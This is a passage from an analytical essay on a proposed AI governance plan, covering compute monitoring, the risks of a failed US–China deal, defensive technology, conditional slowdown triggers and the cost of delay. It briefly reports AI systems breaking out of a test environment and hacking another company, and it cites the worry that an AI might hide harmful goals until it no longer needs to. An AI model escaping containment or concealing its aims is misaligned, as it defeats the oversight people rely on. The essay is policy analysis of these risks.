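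A broken deal is more likely, and could leave the world worse off than no deal. Plan A pauses improvements in software from about 2030 but lets companies keep adding chips. According to Forethought, total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal failed in 2033, the explosion would therefore run 25 times as fast as it would have before the deal, so one that would have taken a year would take two weeks. If the deal failed in 2040, it would run about 600 times as fast and take less than a day.

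The harm a failed deal could do depends on how high the risk was without one. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent without a deal and 10 per cent with one that lasts, and the deal has an even chance of lasting. If failure returned the risk to 20 per cent, the deal would lower the average risk to 15 per cent. If failure raised the risk to 30 per cent, the average would be 20 per cent, the same as without a deal. Someone who puts the original risk at 99 per cent can ignore this problem, since a faster explosion could add only one more point. Plan A is therefore a riskier choice for people who are moderately worried about AI than for people who are nearly certain of doom.

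The authors seem to expect failure to be less harmful than Forethought fears. They put the risk of catastrophe under Plan A at 15 per cent and the risk that the deal fails at 50 per cent. Even if every catastrophe followed from a failed deal, 30 per cent of failures would end in catastrophe. Kokotajlo thinks an ordinary race is more dangerous than that. The estimates may come from different members of the team, so they may not be entirely consistent. One author argues that a deal that lasted only three years would still help, because researchers would have spent those years using better AIs to study safety.

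The authors also give Plan A, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, so campaigning for it may produce something else. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in Mowshowitz's collection that a poorer version would still be useful and could lead to a better one. But Scott Alexander admits that a government might keep only the parts that concentrate power. Such a version could make tyranny more likely while doing less to prevent catastrophe.

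### What drives opinions on monitoring

Mowshowitz sees a "remarkably high correlation" between calling controls on compute authoritarian and denying that superintelligence is coming soon. He thinks views on monitoring should depend mostly on this forecast. In his view, people who expect progress to taper off after human-level AI can judge a plan mainly by how governments might abuse it, while people who expect AI to go far beyond human ability will find such a plan much harder to dismiss.

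Séb Krier thinks people's reactions depend less on how capable they expect AI to become than on whose abuse of power they fear most. Some worry about AIs taking over, some about companies, and some about governments. In the comparison above, Mowshowitz's explanation concerns C, the reduction in the risk of catastrophe, and Krier's mainly concerns T, the added risk of tyranny.

Neither supports his claim with survey data. A study reported by Gizmodo shows that experts disagree with technology leaders about how fast AI will progress. The experts gave a 23 per cent chance to a scenario of rapid progress in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, finds new cures for cancer and finishes years of research in days or weeks. One of them thought major systems take longer than four or five years to change radically. But experts who doubt rapid progress may still support or oppose monitoring.

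A useful survey would ask the same people when they expect superintelligence, whose power they fear most, and which kinds of monitoring they would accept. The results would support Krier if people with the same forecast still divided over monitoring according to whom they feared, and Mowshowitz if they did not. A correlation would not show which belief came first. Mowshowitz suspects that some people reject the idea that superintelligence is coming because they want to keep worrying about governments, or that both opinions come from an assumption that life will stay roughly normal. Someone who fears companies could just as easily come to believe in superintelligence because it makes companies look more dangerous.

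Both accounts have exceptions. 1a3orn takes powerful AI seriously and opposes Plan A partly for that reason. A reader of Mowshowitz's essay argued that a pause might be worthwhile even without superintelligence, because it would give countries time to agree on preventing mass cyberattacks.

Reactions to Plan A are also a poor measure of opinion on monitoring, because the plan contains so much else. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the plan's advice as "slow everything down". Mowshowitz expected people to talk most about the slowdown, then about the deal with China, and then about monitoring compute. Someone may dislike the plan because they think China would never sign, whatever their view of monitoring.

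### Buterin's case for defence

Vitalik Buterin is unsure how powerful AI will become, so he looks for measures that would be worthwhile however powerful it gets. His programme is called d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for words such as defensive, decentralised and democratic. *d/acc*, in describing Buterin (2025), presents the programme as a middle path between unchecked acceleration and authoritarian control.

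The programme includes cryptography, secure and open hardware, and mathematical proofs that software works as intended. It also covers protection against pandemics, secure supplies of food and other basic resources, and better ways for the public to find out what is true. People will benefit from software that is harder to hack and buildings that spread less disease even if AI turns out to be ordinary, and the same improvements will give attackers fewer easy targets if AI becomes dangerous. These measures appeal to libertarians because they reduce the risk of catastrophe without requiring an authority to watch anyone.

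Defence may not be enough, though. Mowshowitz supports these measures but thinks they would not solve the problem of superintelligence, and says Buterin realises this. Secure software can keep an intruder out of a power plant, but it does not help if the owners put an AI in charge because their competitors have done so. Kokotajlo thinks most misuse by small groups is manageable, except for biological weapons, where attack may be easier than defence. Buterin has argued that having one field where attack is easier need not be fatal. He is also wary of work on defensive weapons, because an inventor inspired by one war cannot control how armies use the invention in the next.

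Plan A would combine monitoring with defence by spending a small part of the wealth from AI on defensive technology. Buterin welcomes the plan's threat of "mutually assured compute destruction", which would let any one of two to five powers halt AI for everyone. He prefers this to a switch that a few powers could use against their enemies while exempting themselves.

### Agreeing in advance on when to slow down

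Buterin also suggests a conditional deal between the two sides. They would name events that would show AI had become dangerous, and agree to be much more open to a slowdown if enough of them happened within a set period. His tentative examples are "super-pandemics", unemployment above 25 per cent, and something involving "slaughterbots" (small autonomous killing machines).

Both sides could accept a slowdown that begins only if certain triggers occur, because they disagree about how likely the triggers are. Suppose a sceptic thinks they have a 5 per cent chance of occurring within ten years, and a worried person thinks they have a 60 per cent chance. By their own estimates, the sceptic gives up little and the worried person will probably get the slowdown. Afterwards, whoever was right would have a stronger claim to set policy. Buterin chose harms as the triggers, instead of feats of AI, because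 many sceptics expect AI to become very capable but doubt that the results will be terrible.

The triggers would need careful definition, because mass unemployment and pandemics can both occur without AI. Unemployment in the United States reached about 25 per cent in 1933. If the deal required proof that AI was responsible, companies and governments could spend months disputing the cause. Buterin's version commits people only to being more open-minded about a slowdown. A firmer version would start the slowdown automatically, but fewer sceptics would agree to it.

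Mowshowitz would love such a deal if it were credible, but asks who would make it and why anyone would honour it. He says people have rushed past many events they once regarded as obvious red lines. One possible example came in July 2026, when OpenAI's systems broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Many people might have listed such an event as a trigger a few years earlier, and Kokotajlo treats it as a real loss of control.

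Even if a trigger were honoured, it could come too late. Kokotajlo warns that a capable AI with the wrong goals might hide them until it no longer needed to, so the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself. Monitoring equipment also takes one or two years to develop, so if a trigger occurred at the start of a year-long intelligence explosion, the equipment would arrive at the end of it or later. Building the equipment in advance would create the kind of ready-made system that Bostrom admitted a tyrant could use.

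Earlier triggers for a slowdown would help, such as AI doing most of a leading company's research without assistance. But sceptics would be less willing to accept them, since they expect AI to pass such milestones harmlessly. Companies would also control much of the evidence, so the deal would need outside auditors before any slowdown began.

The Covid pandemic gives some support to both sides. Mowshowitz recalls that measures that had seemed impossible, such as long lockdowns, suddenly became policy, and he thinks more planning in January and February 2020 would have been extremely valuable. But he had not expected the restrictions to continue indefinitely without either solving the problem or collapsing. A conditional deal should therefore specify the events that would end a slowdown as well as those that would start it.

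### Can monitoring be dismantled?

A government can delete a register of chips in an afternoon and remove a network tap in a few days. Persuading officials to give up a power they find useful is much harder, and so is making sure they have destroyed every copy of the data they collected. The American telephone surveillance programme ended only after the agency running it lost interest, and the bank reporting required by a 1970 law is still growing.

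Plan A calls for progress under the deal to be reversible, meaning mainly the growth in compute. In one version, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country could destroy the other's new data centres without attacking the other's homeland. That would return the world to roughly the amount of compute it had before the deal.

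Forethought doubts that a government would carry out a threat to destroy a rival's data centres. Fear of retaliation deters countries from launching nuclear missiles, and it would also discourage China from destroying American data centres, since China would lose its own in return. To prevent a quick recovery, the two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres automatically if they detected a violation. That would make the threat more credible, but it would give AI systems a power that voters and courts could not revoke in time.

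Forethought leans towards a different order, in which governments would first ban new chip factories and data centres and let AI improve slowly through software. If that proved unsafe, they could allow more chips later, whereas a government that had allowed the chips first would struggle to get rid of them. This is a good argument for keeping options open, but the plan would restrict free inquiry. Hidden projects can copy software more easily than chips, so developers would have to guard their research more closely instead of publishing it.

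A reader of the launch announcement argued that uncertainty about the right policy favours plans that people can amend, and that a company cannot take back research it has published. A company can still publish secret research later, although the public would have no way of checking it in the meantime.

### Can lost time be recovered?

If monitoring turned out to be unnecessary, companies could still build the AI they had postponed, but some people would have died waiting for a cure. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived, delaying it by ten years would result in 600 million deaths, or 7.5 per cent of a population of 8 billion. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 7.5 percentage points.

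The person who expects monitoring to reduce a 20 per cent risk to 10 per cent would pass this test, with 2.5 points left to offset the added risk of tyranny. If monitoring raised that risk by 2 points, it would be justified only if tyranny were at most 1.25 times as bad as extinction, instead of five times. The person who starts at 1 per cent would fail the test even if the risk of tyranny were zero. These figures overstate the harm from Plan A's delay, because no technology would end all deaths at once and the plan expects AI to deliver many cures before 2040. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept a much longer delay to avoid extinction.

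A long delay has other dangers. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander notes that while researchers make AI safer, risk keeps accumulating from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other threats that AI might help with. At some point, another year of waiting does more harm than good. He thinks this consideration alone would allow a delay of decades, but not centuries.
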